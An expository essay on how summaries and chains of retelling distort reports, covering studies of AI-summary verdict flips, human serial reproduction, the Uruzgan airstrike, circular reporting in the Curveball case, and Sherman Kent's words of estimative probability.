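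In a side test on 150 documents, the researchers varied summary length from 5 bullets to 40. Longer summaries shifted the probabilities less, but verdicts still flipped far more often than on rereading. When four different models summarized the same documents, any two models' summaries led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries made verdicts more optimistic, and others made them more pessimistic, so an organization that uses a single summarizer could end up with consistently slanted verdicts without noticing.

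Lee and colleagues have some evidence that a summary which flips a verdict does not improve the decision, though in principle it could by cutting distractions. Their evidence comes from a commercial product that forecasts share returns. They scored its forecasts by how well they ranked companies by their actual returns in the next quarter. Their figures imply that forecasts from plain summaries scored about an eighth lower than forecasts from the full documents. They published only relative changes, so it is hard to know how good the forecasts were to begin with.

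### Testing whether the missing context was to blame

To see what the summaries lost, the researchers used an AI model to split each document into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts gave the main news, such as a rise in sales. Context facts qualified that news with caveats, comparisons, causes or offsetting news. The rest was boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the plain summaries. Earnings calls lost less context because they are shorter, so more of each call fitted into 20 bullets.

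This showed that qualifiers disappeared, but not that losing them changed the verdicts. To test this, the researchers took the summaries that had flipped a verdict, added the missing context facts at the end, and had the model read them again. For filings, this restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. As a control, adding the same number of boilerplate facts, or facts picked at random from the same filing, restored it in 16 to 19%. Some verdicts were presumably so close that almost any extra text could change them back.

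Roughly half of the 37% of flips that reversed might have done so whatever the researchers added. The other half is good evidence that missing context changes decisions. But 63% of the flips remained after the context was restored, so something else also affected the decisions, perhaps the choice of headlines or the order of the facts. The evidence is weaker for earnings calls, where context reversed 33% of the flips and the controls reversed 19 to 27%.

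The instructions may also have caused some of the damage. The prompt for plain summaries required exactly one fact in each bullet, so a summarizer could not write "sales rose 12%, mostly because of an acquisition" on one line. It had to put the acquisition in a second bullet or leave it out. A person asked for a paragraph of the same length could have added the qualifier to the main claim in a few words, so the 31.5% may overstate the effect of shortening alone.

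### Two attempts at a remedy

The simpler remedy was a better prompt. The summarizer still had 20 bullets, but it was told to keep each number with the context needed to understand it, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast, and to include a caveat when it would change the interpretation. This cut the flip rate on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. The improvement on earnings calls was small enough that it could be due to chance.

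The new prompt also told the summarizer that the reader would choose between bear, neutral and bull, and that the summary should lead to the same choice as the source. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of keeping qualifiers from the benefit of knowing what the reader has to decide. In practice this may not matter much, since an adviser often knows what decision the minister faces and can tell the summarizer.

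The more elaborate remedy, Agentic Context Compression, started with two summaries written using the improved prompt, one by GPT-5.4-mini and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An AI agent then looked for points on which the two differed, searched the original for the relevant passages, and made at least four checks. It chose the summary that exaggerated less or, if they were about equal, the one that covered more of the source. The agent had to take one summary whole, because in early trials its edits tended to separate facts from their context again. Through this process, it rejected the rosy summary of the Lockheed Martin call, which GPT-5.4-mini had written despite instructions to keep important caveats.

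The procedure cut the flip rate on filings to 19.5%, a clear improvement on the plain summary. Its advantage over the better prompt alone was too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the gain on filings came from a change of wording that added $1.37 to the cost of summarizing all 300. The checking seems to have helped more with earnings calls, where the agent's choices led to 3.7 percentage points fewer flips than picking one of the two summaries at random, though that comparison used only one of the two decision models. Even with the best method, nearly one filing in five produced a different verdict, almost three times the rate for rereading.

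It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to incidents. All the documents came from large companies. A guard's radio call needs much less cutting than a quarterly filing, though an AI agent's transcript may need more. The experiment also used only small, cheap models. A stronger model might lose less when it summarizes, or be less easily swayed when it reads.

### When people read the summaries

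Two other recent studies tested AI summaries on human readers, though the decisions were about shopping.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that AI summaries changed the tone of the original in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models tested. It also found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, this happened because the summaries described the products more positively.

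A summary can also make a review harsher. An earlier version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who was returning a tablet because it had too little storage. The customer also called it fun, useful for the price, light and attractive, and still enjoyed it most of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the main complaints and dropped most of the praise, though that model is now long out of date. A second model, used to judge tone, rated the review neutral and the summary negative.

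In that earlier version, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would not obviously increase tablet sales. The 32% is therefore probably specific to the reviews that people read, not typical of summaries in general. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the researchers also acknowledged the decisions were low-stakes.

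*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a summary influences someone who also sees the source. The researchers showed 278 people the Amazon pages for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and asked how they felt about each product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Some people then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and others read the reviews first. The researchers had rewritten Amazon's real summaries by hand to make matching positive and negative versions, so the experiment measured how much a summary sways people, not how much an AI model loses when it writes one.

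On average, the summary moved people's opinion of the product by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, up if it was positive and down if it was negative. The estimates imply a shift of about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.4 when they read it after. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones. When read first, a negative summary moved opinions by about 1.5 points and a positive one by about 0.3, perhaps partly because the sellers' descriptions had already given people a good impression. Nobody in this experiment judged incidents, but if the same is true of them, an alarming summary will influence leaders most when they read it before any raw report, as they usually do.

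The customer reviews, by contrast, had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the two conflicted, people moved further toward the reviews, so reading the source late could still undo a first impression. But they consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. People who underestimate how much a summary swayed them have less reason to read the source.

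## What changes when a report is retold

Most incident reports go through several more relays after the first summary. An early mistake stays in, and later relays add their own.

Psychologists use *serial reproduction*, a controlled version of the game of telephone, to study how accounts change when they are retold. One person reads a text or hears a description and retells it to a second person, who retells it to a third, and so on. The researcher keeps every version to see what changed at each step.

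Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, introduced the method in *Remembering* (1932). His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale in which a young man joins a war party, realizes that his companions are ghosts, and dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. Each participant wrote the story down from memory, and the next one read only that version. The tenth version in one chain had no ghosts, only a man out fishing who joined a fight and died of his wound. Bartlett also found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and that some conclusions were reversed. Participants often thought they had kept everything important.

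Gordon Allport and Leo Postman tested spoken retelling in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One person looked at a slide and described about twenty details of it to someone who couldn't see it, who told the next person, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, most of them near the start. The remaining details became more prominent, and people changed them to fit what they expected. One slide showed a white man with a razor arguing with a Black man in a subway car. In more than half of the chains that began with this slide, somebody said the Black man was holding the razor.

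Nobody in these chains could take notes or ask a question, so the losses are probably larger than in a working operations center. In 1967, the psychologists Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson found that people recalling Bartlett's story made fewer errors when told to be strictly accurate.

### Campbell's list of errors

Donald Campbell drew on this kind of research for his 1958 catalogue of errors, *Systematic Error on the Part of Human Links in Communication Systems*. A systematic error goes in the same direction every time, like that of a scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy. Comparing ten officers' reports will expose most of their random slips, but if all ten lean toward the story they expect, their reports will agree and still be wrong. The table lists the main errors Campbell described, with invented examples.

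| Error | What the relay does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | Passes on a shorter, simpler message | "Two loud bangs, far off, then a glow" becomes "two explosions" |
| Loss of the middle | Remembers the beginning and end best | A pilot reports smoke, a fuel reading and a plan to land, and the fuel reading disappears |
| Closure | Fills gaps so that the story makes sense | "A blast, and a truck driving away" becomes "the bombers fled in a truck" |
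| Sharper contrast | Turns a matter of degree into yes or no | "Some of the crew seem dazed" becomes "crew incapacitated" |
| Central tendency | Pulls unusual quantities toward the usual ones | An officer used to raids by five drones hears "thirty" and writes "a dozen or so" |
| Assimilation to earlier messages | Makes a new message resemble previous ones | After a week of drone alerts, an unexplained bang becomes a drone |
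| Assimilation to the relay's own views | Shifts the message toward what the relay believes | An engineer who trusts a valve reports a faulty sensor instead of an open valve |
| Pleasing the receiver | Shifts the message toward what the listener rewards | A plant manager who hates false alarms hears about a "minor leak" |

Some of these errors have opposite effects. Sharper contrast makes a report more extreme, while central tendency makes it less so. The list can therefore explain almost any change after the fact, but it does not predict which error will have the larger effect in a particular case. It is more useful as a guide to what to check, since a suspiciously tidy story or a perfectly typical number may be a result of retelling.

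### How errors add up along a chain

Information theory sets a limit on what any relay can achieve. *Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let X be what happened, Y the raw report and Z the relay's version. If the relay has only Y to go on, then:

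I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Under the *data processing inequality*, a relay's version of a report cannot contain more information about the event than the raw report did, however skillfully the relay rewrites it. It can contain just as much if the relay keeps everything relevant, and it may well be easier to understand.

The condition that the relay has only Y matters because an analyst who has also read a week of drone reports can add information. That information does not strengthen the guard's evidence about the bangs.

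A simple example shows how fast the losses can build up. Suppose a report contains one yes-or-no fact, such as whether anyone fired on the depot, and each relay independently reverses it with probability 0.1. Let pₙ be the chance that the fact is wrong after n relays. The next version is wrong if the relay faithfully repeats a wrong fact or reverses a correct one:

pₙ₊₁ = 0.9pₙ + 0.1(1 − pₙ) = 0.1 + 0.8pₙ

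Starting from a correct report, this gives:

pₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2

The chance that a yes-or-no report is wrong is 10% after one relay, 18% after two and about 30% after four. If yes and no were equally likely at first, the report carries 0.53 bits of information after the first relay and only 0.12 after the fourth. After ten relays the chance of error is about 45%, so the report is hardly better than a random guess.

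Some reversals in this example cancel each other out. The errors Campbell describes tend to go in one direction, which is worse because they accumulate. Suppose each relay turns "no attack" into "attack" with probability 0.1 but never does the opposite. A true report of no attack then has a 34% chance of arriving as a report of an attack after four relays, and a 65% chance after ten (1 − 0.9ⁿ for n relays). With enough relays, nearly every report would describe an attack, whether or not one had happened.

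### Hospital handovers

Hospital staff pass on reports about patients at every change of shift, and two small British experiments measured how much of the information was retained. Each used 12 simulated patients and five consecutive handovers. Pothier, Monteiro and colleagues tested nurses in *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (2005). When the nurses only talked, they had lost all the data after three handovers. When they also took notes, they retained 31% correctly after five. With a typed sheet as well as the conversation, they lost very little.

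In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues tested how much information doctors retained over five handovers. The doctors retained 2.5% when they only spoke, 85.5% when they took notes and 99% when they used a printed sheet.

Twelve patients are hard to remember at once, so speech alone would presumably do better for a single incident. The two note-taking results are harder to reconcile. If the same share is lost at each handover, retaining 31% after five means keeping about 79% each time, and retaining 85.5% means keeping about 97%. A difference that might seem tolerable in one handover becomes very large after five. The printed sheet worked so well because the original data was passed on with each retelling, so nobody depended on the previous person's memory.

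### The Uruzgan airstrike

On February 21, 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. They killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes them as villagers, including students, shopkeepers and people going to medical appointments.

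An American Special Forces team and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod, several miles away. The team's commander, an Army captain, couldn't see the vehicles, which a Predator drone was filming. Video analysts in Florida typed what they saw to the drone's crew in Nevada. The pilot then radioed the team's joint terminal attack controller, a sergeant, who informed the captain. According to Huffington Post's *Kill Chain*, the team could communicate with the crew only through the sergeant, and with the analysts only through the crew.

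Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* uses the file of the Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, to reconstruct the messages. The table shows what happened to the analysts' main reports. The time of the third report comes from radio transcripts quoted by Type Investigations.

| Local time | Analysts in Florida | Drone crew to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 a.m. | One child, then two children, near an SUV | "Two possible children" |
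| About 7:10 | Vehicles leaving the area, too far from the troops to be flanking them | Not passed on |
| 7:38 | 21 military-age males, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens" |
| Soon afterwards | Only one adolescent | "Only one adolescent" |

People who relay a report usually drop its doubts, but in the first exchange the pilot added some. The analysts had written "children", and he complained to his crew that they should have written "possible child". He later told McHale that the crew called something "possible" when a screener reported it and the crew wasn't sure. The habit was defensible, since nobody in the crew had seen a child. But three minutes after that exchange, when the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup, the pilot reported a potential use of human shields without consulting the analysts.

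The crew's handling of the second report probably did more harm. The captain believed that the vehicles were trying to outflank his troops. The analysts thought the vehicles had already passed every road that would have let them do so, and told the crew this twice. The crew replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot then told the controller that the road was trending south, toward the troops. The pilot later said that treating the vehicles as a possible threat was the "most conservative call", because it protected the soldiers on the ground. When investigators asked the controller what the convoy could have done to avoid the attack, he answered "travelled north". The direction of travel evidently mattered a great deal to the people making the decision, but they never received the analysts' view of it.

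When the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew answered without first checking with the analysts. The analysts agreed that the children were adolescents, then reduced the number to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous, although the pilot had not reported that the adolescent was armed. About an hour later, the pilot briefed the helicopter crews on 21 military-age males and about three rifles. According to the transcripts that Type Investigations quotes, the pilot did not mention an adolescent in that briefing.

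The captain's request for helicopters also changed as it was passed on. He asked for an "AirTIC", a Special Forces procedure for bringing aircraft close before any fighting starts. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become a "TIC", short for troops in contact, which means that soldiers are already exchanging fire. The lieutenant in charge of the two helicopters radioed after takeoff that they were responding to trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban. Geographical Imaginations recounts that more than an hour later, the drone's pilot was still telling the controller that he hadn't seen a mortar or anything similar.

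McHale concluded that the captain "lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles", and that the drone crew had led the troops to believe the vehicles held only armed military-age males. He also blamed command posts that had enough information to see that the convoy was no imminent threat but failed to tell the captain. Air Force General Robert Otto, who ran a separate investigation, wrote that the crew's faulty communications let adolescents "be transformed into military aged males". McHale accepted an officer's description of a "Top Gun" mentality among Predator crews, but Otto saw nothing resembling one.

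Journalists then retold the findings in different ways. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* followed McHale in saying that the crew had deprived the captain of vital information. The same newspaper's *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* said that the pilot and the captain both disregarded the analysts' warnings about children, and dated the strike to 2009.

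The transcripts support some of each account. The controller did hear about possible children and then about an adolescent. But McHale found that everyone involved had assumed that all adult men, and even teenagers old enough to fight, were legitimate targets. If every report had been relayed perfectly, the captain would have learned that trained observers thought the convoy was driving away. He still would not have learned about the women, because the analysts had missed them, and the assumption about legitimate targets would have remained.

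### Chains of language models

Researchers can run the same experiment on language models much more cheaply and for many more rounds. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it, a reversal similar to those Bartlett observed.

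To measure the losses, the researchers had a stronger model split each version into single facts and check them against the original. News articles lost facts roughly five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. In the most complicated setup, with two models and four foreign languages in every round, only about 5% of the facts still matched after ten rounds. Each of those rounds involved five translations, so the text had been translated fifty times, which makes the size of the loss less surprising.

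Rephrasing is closer to relaying an incident report. The researchers told models to reword 30 news articles while keeping their full meaning, and accuracy still declined steadily over 100 rounds. It fell fastest when a chain included three models.

Losses fell with a stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, and with a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With the temperature close to zero, texts going through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. This result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that distortion is unavoidable. A model with almost no randomness gives nearly the same output whenever it gets the same input, so once a text comes through a round unchanged, it will probably stay that way.

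The models in these chains were all small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and are now far behind the best. An incident report is also retold only a handful of times, rather than a hundred. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would lose, but the effects of the prompt and the temperature are more likely to carry over.

An earlier experiment looked at where such chains end up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models that are now history. They told the models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line to predict each property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

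final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, I/(1 − s), which the researchers call an *attractor*. They define its strength as 1 − s. If s is 0, the strength is 1 and every text ends up at the same value, wherever it started. If s is close to 1, the texts keep most of their original differences.

Perez and colleagues found that toxicity had the strongest attractor, and rude texts quickly became polite. Attractors were weakest when the models only had to rephrase and strongest when they could continue the text freely. In an incident report, replacing an angry witness's message with a polite, standard version might lose something important. But the researchers did not measure whether the facts were preserved, so their results are about tone and style.

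The wording of the task can also change the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reran another team's telephone game, in which 15 AI agents passed on a message with instructions to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted significantly faster. In a third version, the researchers told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The drift did not differ significantly from the drift without the accuracy instruction, but the result was close to the usual threshold for significance, so it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally inaccurate.

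*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw, because its subject is whether AI agents behave like people when left alone. But anyone setting up a reporting chain would want to include the instruction. The effect also fits what Gauld and Stephenson found with human memory.

However, models and people seem to lose information for different reasons. Bartlett's participants and the nurses forgot things, whereas a model normally has the whole previous message available but still rewords it. Human retellings nearly always get shorter. In Perez and colleagues' chains, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 but longer with GPT-4o-mini. When a report gets longer as it is retold, the retelling may be adding details that nobody saw.

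An organization may also use one model at every step, so the same bias affects the report each time. Using several models may not fix this. When Mohamed and colleagues combined two models, translating through French gave slightly worse results than either model alone. Translating through Thai gave results between those of the two models.

### When AI agents hand work to each other

Many organizations now divide a job among several AI agents that send each other messages. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what information is lost in those messages. They compared a chain of agents, each doing part of a task and passing a short message to the next, with a single agent that did the same parts in the same order and could see everything that had happened so far.

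The researchers describe the benefit of the short message with a formula:

Gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ

M is everything the first agent saw and did, and m is the message it passes on. H(M | m) is the amount of material the message leaves out, which counts as a benefit because the next agent has less to wade through. Δ is the information lost that the next agent needed:

Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

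Here Y is the correct result of the next step, and X is what the next agent already has, including its instructions. Because the message is made only from M, Δ can't be negative, again by the data processing inequality. The factor β gives the loss more weight when the next agent is more capable, on the theory that a strong model can handle clutter and gets more out of the details.

The table shows how much higher or lower success rates were with short messages than with the full record, in percentage points.

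| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Online shopping | Prices, features and pages visited | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office work | Exact names, times and earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel planning with strict limits | The whole plan so far | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

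Short messages helped when the next agent needed one simple fact, but they hurt all three models in office work, where the agent needed exact details of the kind that rarely survived in Bartlett's chains. When the researchers removed necessary facts from the messages in two of the tasks, every model succeeded less often. The strongest model's success rate at household chores fell from 89.5% to 84.3% when the messages left out the object's location and state.

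The claim that stronger models lose more from short messages has less support. It depends heavily on one very large drop, in travel planning, and the strongest model tested was still fairly small. The researchers also inferred β from how capable the models were instead of measuring it directly.

Still, the results help explain why a summary can be useful even though, by the data processing inequality, it can't add information. A reader who would get lost in the full record may decide better from a good summary, but one who could have handled the record loses by not seeing it. Yu and colleagues also prove that a team of agents with no limit on message size can do anything a single agent can, by passing on the full record at each step. A duty officer can't recite everything the guard and the other posts reported, but an AI agent can often attach the full record to its message, so the next reader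 can go back to it when a detail matters.

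## How guesses and repeated sources come to look like confirmed facts

Passing on only a conclusion, without the evidence for it, saves the next reader a lot of work. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption and did not think organizations could do without it. But the reader can't tell how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and has to trust whoever drew it. If that person was only 70% sure, the reader may still treat the matter as settled.

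### A doubtful report of an order

Suppose the minister's intelligence staff think there is a 20% chance that the enemy is planning an attack this week. A listening post then reports, through heavy static, that the enemy has ordered its drone unit to prepare. The enemy gives such an order in 80% of the weeks when it is planning an attack and, because of exercises, in 20% of the weeks when it isn't. The listening post is right 70% of the time, whether or not there was an order. The table shows what would happen on average over 1,000 such weeks.

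| | Attack planned | No attack planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Real order, reported | 112 | 112 | 224 |
| No order, but the post reports one | 12 | 192 | 204 |
| All weeks with a report | 124 | 304 | 428 |

The listening post reports an order in 428 weeks, and the enemy is planning an attack in 124 of them, or 29%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

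P(attack | report) = (0.62 × 0.2) / (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.8) ≈ 0.29

Here 0.62 is the chance of receiving the report if the enemy is planning an attack (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and 0.38 is the chance of receiving it if the enemy isn't (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3).

Now suppose the duty officer leaves out the static and writes "enemy drone unit ordered to prepare". A reader who takes this as fact will consider only the 224 weeks with a real order. The enemy was planning an attack in 112 of those, so the reader will put the probability that it is planning one now at 0.50. A minister who would evacuate the fuel depot if that probability were above 0.40 would evacuate it after reading the summary but not after reading the original report.

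The officer picked the likelier reading, but the order was real in only 224 of the 428 weeks with a report (52%). The officer therefore stated a reading as fact when it was only slightly more likely than not to be right.

### How people handle unreliable reports

Psychologists call this *multistage inference*, because the reader has to reason from the report to the order and then from the order to the attack. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson's *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (1973) describes a well-known account of how people go wrong. According to this hypothesis, people treat the most likely answer at one stage as certain at the next, ignoring the alternatives.

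*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes a U.S. Army test of 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters. One urn held mostly red balls and another mostly blue, in proportions the men knew. They had to say which urn a sample of balls came from, and at what odds. They didn't see the sample, but heard about it from an "agent" who told the truth 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time.

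The men allowed for the agents' unreliability, but most of them used the wrong method. Of the 21 whose answers Johnson analyzed, 20 said they had worked out the odds as though the report were true and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. This method can give badly wrong odds. Suppose one urn is 95% red, the other is 95% blue, and an agent who is right 60% of the time reports one red ball. If the report were certain, the odds in favor of the red urn would be 19 to 1. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 11.4 to 1, but the correct odds are only about 1.4 to 1. The discount has to be much larger because a false report of red means that the ball was blue, which is strong evidence for the other urn.

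In the border example, the same shortcut would multiply the even odds of an attack by 0.7, giving a probability of about 0.41. That is closer to the truth than 0.50, but still high enough that the depot would be emptied.

The men's answers were mostly too cautious, however. They tended to give lower odds than the evidence justified even when the agent was fully reliable, so they were applying too small a discount for unreliability to odds that were already too low. Their odds were generally too high only with the least reliable agent. The experiment is good evidence that people discount unreliable sources incorrectly, but not that they always believe them too much.

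A second Army experiment was closer to a reporting chain. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, describe how 18 enlisted men tried to work out a division's type, such as armored or mechanized. Sometimes they had evidence about the division itself, and sometimes they had to infer its type from evidence about one of its battalions or companies. The more stages there were between the evidence and the division, the more extreme their estimates became compared with the correct ones. The men didn't appreciate how much less certain each extra stage should have made them.

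Johnson and Halpin thought people should judge each piece of evidence and let a computer combine the judgments. In a trial, intelligence officers with such a system gave a higher probability to what the enemy eventually did, and gave it earlier, than those without one. But the researchers had supplied the probabilities linking the stages, which may have given the officers with the system an unfair advantage. In practice, analysts also rarely know that a listening post is right exactly 70% of the time.

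### One source counted three times

*Circular reporting* happens when one source reaches readers by several routes and they mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Suppose a listening post's report appears in a minister's morning summary, a note from an ally and a newspaper. The minister may think there are three sources, but the ally got the report from the minister's own staff, and the newspaper got it from the ally.

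To see what this does to the estimate, it helps to use odds. A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.25 to 1. The report is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63, times as likely if the enemy is planning an attack, so a single report multiplies the odds by 1.63. Someone who thinks there are three independent reports will do this three times:

0.25 × 1.63³ ≈ 1.09, which is a probability of about 0.52

This is higher than the 0.50 the minister would reach if certain that the enemy had given the order. Three doubtful reports of an order can't be stronger evidence of an attack than the order itself, so the calculation must contain another mistake besides counting one report three times. Multiplying the odds this way would be right if the reports concerned three separate matters, each pointing to an attack, but they all concern the same order.

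In *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, Schum and Kelly (1973) derived formulas for how much weight to give several unreliable sources that confirm or contradict each other about one event. If three listening posts, each 70% reliable, really had heard the order independently, the correct probability of an attack would be about 0.44. More posts would raise it toward 0.50 but never above.

Independent confirmation would raise the estimate from 0.29 to 0.44, but a repeated report should leave it at 0.29. Readers may not be able to tell from the text which of these they have, particularly if each relay has reworded the reports. They can only find out by tracing each report to its source. In August 1964, for example, two of the five items that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs settled on as evidence of an attack came from the same translation.

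### Curveball

In the best-known recent case of one source passing for many, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sent out almost 100 reports of what he said, according to the WMD Commission. The DIA never tried to verify his story, and the Germans would not let American officers question him.

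American intelligence agencies wrote in their October 2002 estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. Their information about mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one source, Curveball. The commissioners found that the estimate didn't make this clear to policymakers or tell them about the serious problems with him as a source.

Analysts had three other sources who mentioned mobile facilities, though in much less detail. One of them, supplied by an Iraqi exile group, was a known fabricator. The DIA had issued a separate warning about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using the report again within months and included it in the estimate.

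In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that an eyewitness had described the laboratories and that other sources had corroborated his account. The eyewitness was Curveball, and one of the three other sources Powell mentioned was the known fabricator. Some CIA officers had been raising doubts about Curveball since late 2002, but their managers either found the doubts unconvincing or gave more weight to the analysts who believed him. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion, and in 2011 he admitted to The Guardian that he had made the story up.

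The analysts knew that the hundred reports came from one man, and they had some apparently separate support for what he said, so this was not purely circular reporting. Their estimate failed because readers couldn't see how much of it depended on him. If policymakers had known, they would have had good reason to ask why nobody had checked his story. Knowing might still not have stopped the war, since the case for it also included claims about chemical and nuclear weapons.

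### Words that hide a disagreement

Even an estimate copied word for word can mislead readers, because people understand words of probability differently. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own estimate, about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

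Kent, who sat on the board that had produced the estimate, then asked his fellow members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the sentence together and all agreed to it without noticing how much they disagreed about its meaning. In the border example, an analyst who correctly put the chance of attack at 0.29 and another who wrongly put it at 0.50 could both sign a report calling an attack a serious possibility.

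With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent drew up a table to give each phrase a fixed meaning.

| Phrase | Chance | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | ±6 |
| Probable | 75% | ±12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | ±10 |
| Probably not | 30% | ±10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | ±5 |

On this scale, one analyst would have had to write "probably not" and the other "chances about even", so they would have discovered their disagreement before the minister read anything. Kent also wanted writers to use "possible" only for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate. They were never to add an adjective to it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

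Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. They pointed out that analysts often lack the evidence to choose between one set of odds and another, and that many readers take away only a general impression, however carefully the writer chooses the words. Kent accepted that the argument about readers had some truth, adding, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." He also couldn't enforce his table, because nobody would tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just added wasn't allowed.

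David Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* also supports Kent's point about readers. It found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions. Intelligence agencies have since adopted official scales that define such expressions, but these help only readers who know them.

Early in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba, which became the Bay of Pigs invasion. They concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success", in a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that his team had put the chances at about 30%. On Kent's scale that is "probably not", but many readers would take "fair"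 to mean fairly good. Gray's figure deserves some caution because he gave it after the invasion had failed, when a low estimate would make him look better.

The phrase also left out the Joint Chiefs' caveats. They said that success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They had judged the quality of the exile force from "second and third hand reports", and recommended that American officers go and evaluate it. A president who remembered only the "fair chance" would not have known that the estimate was conditional or that it was based on secondhand information.

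### Scope and certainty in AI summaries

A language model can also make a claim sound firmer without changing any fact in it, for example by widening its scope. If engineers write that a valve stuck in two of forty tests below −10°C, and a model summarizes this as "the valve sticks in cold weather", the reader will probably overestimate the danger.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked for this error in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten models. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the original text in 26 to 73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralized even when explicitly asked to be accurate, and the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones. Much stronger models have since replaced all ten, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

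People overgeneralize too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human ones. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for the models. If people overgeneralized in 20% of summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%, which is a large difference but less than five times as often.

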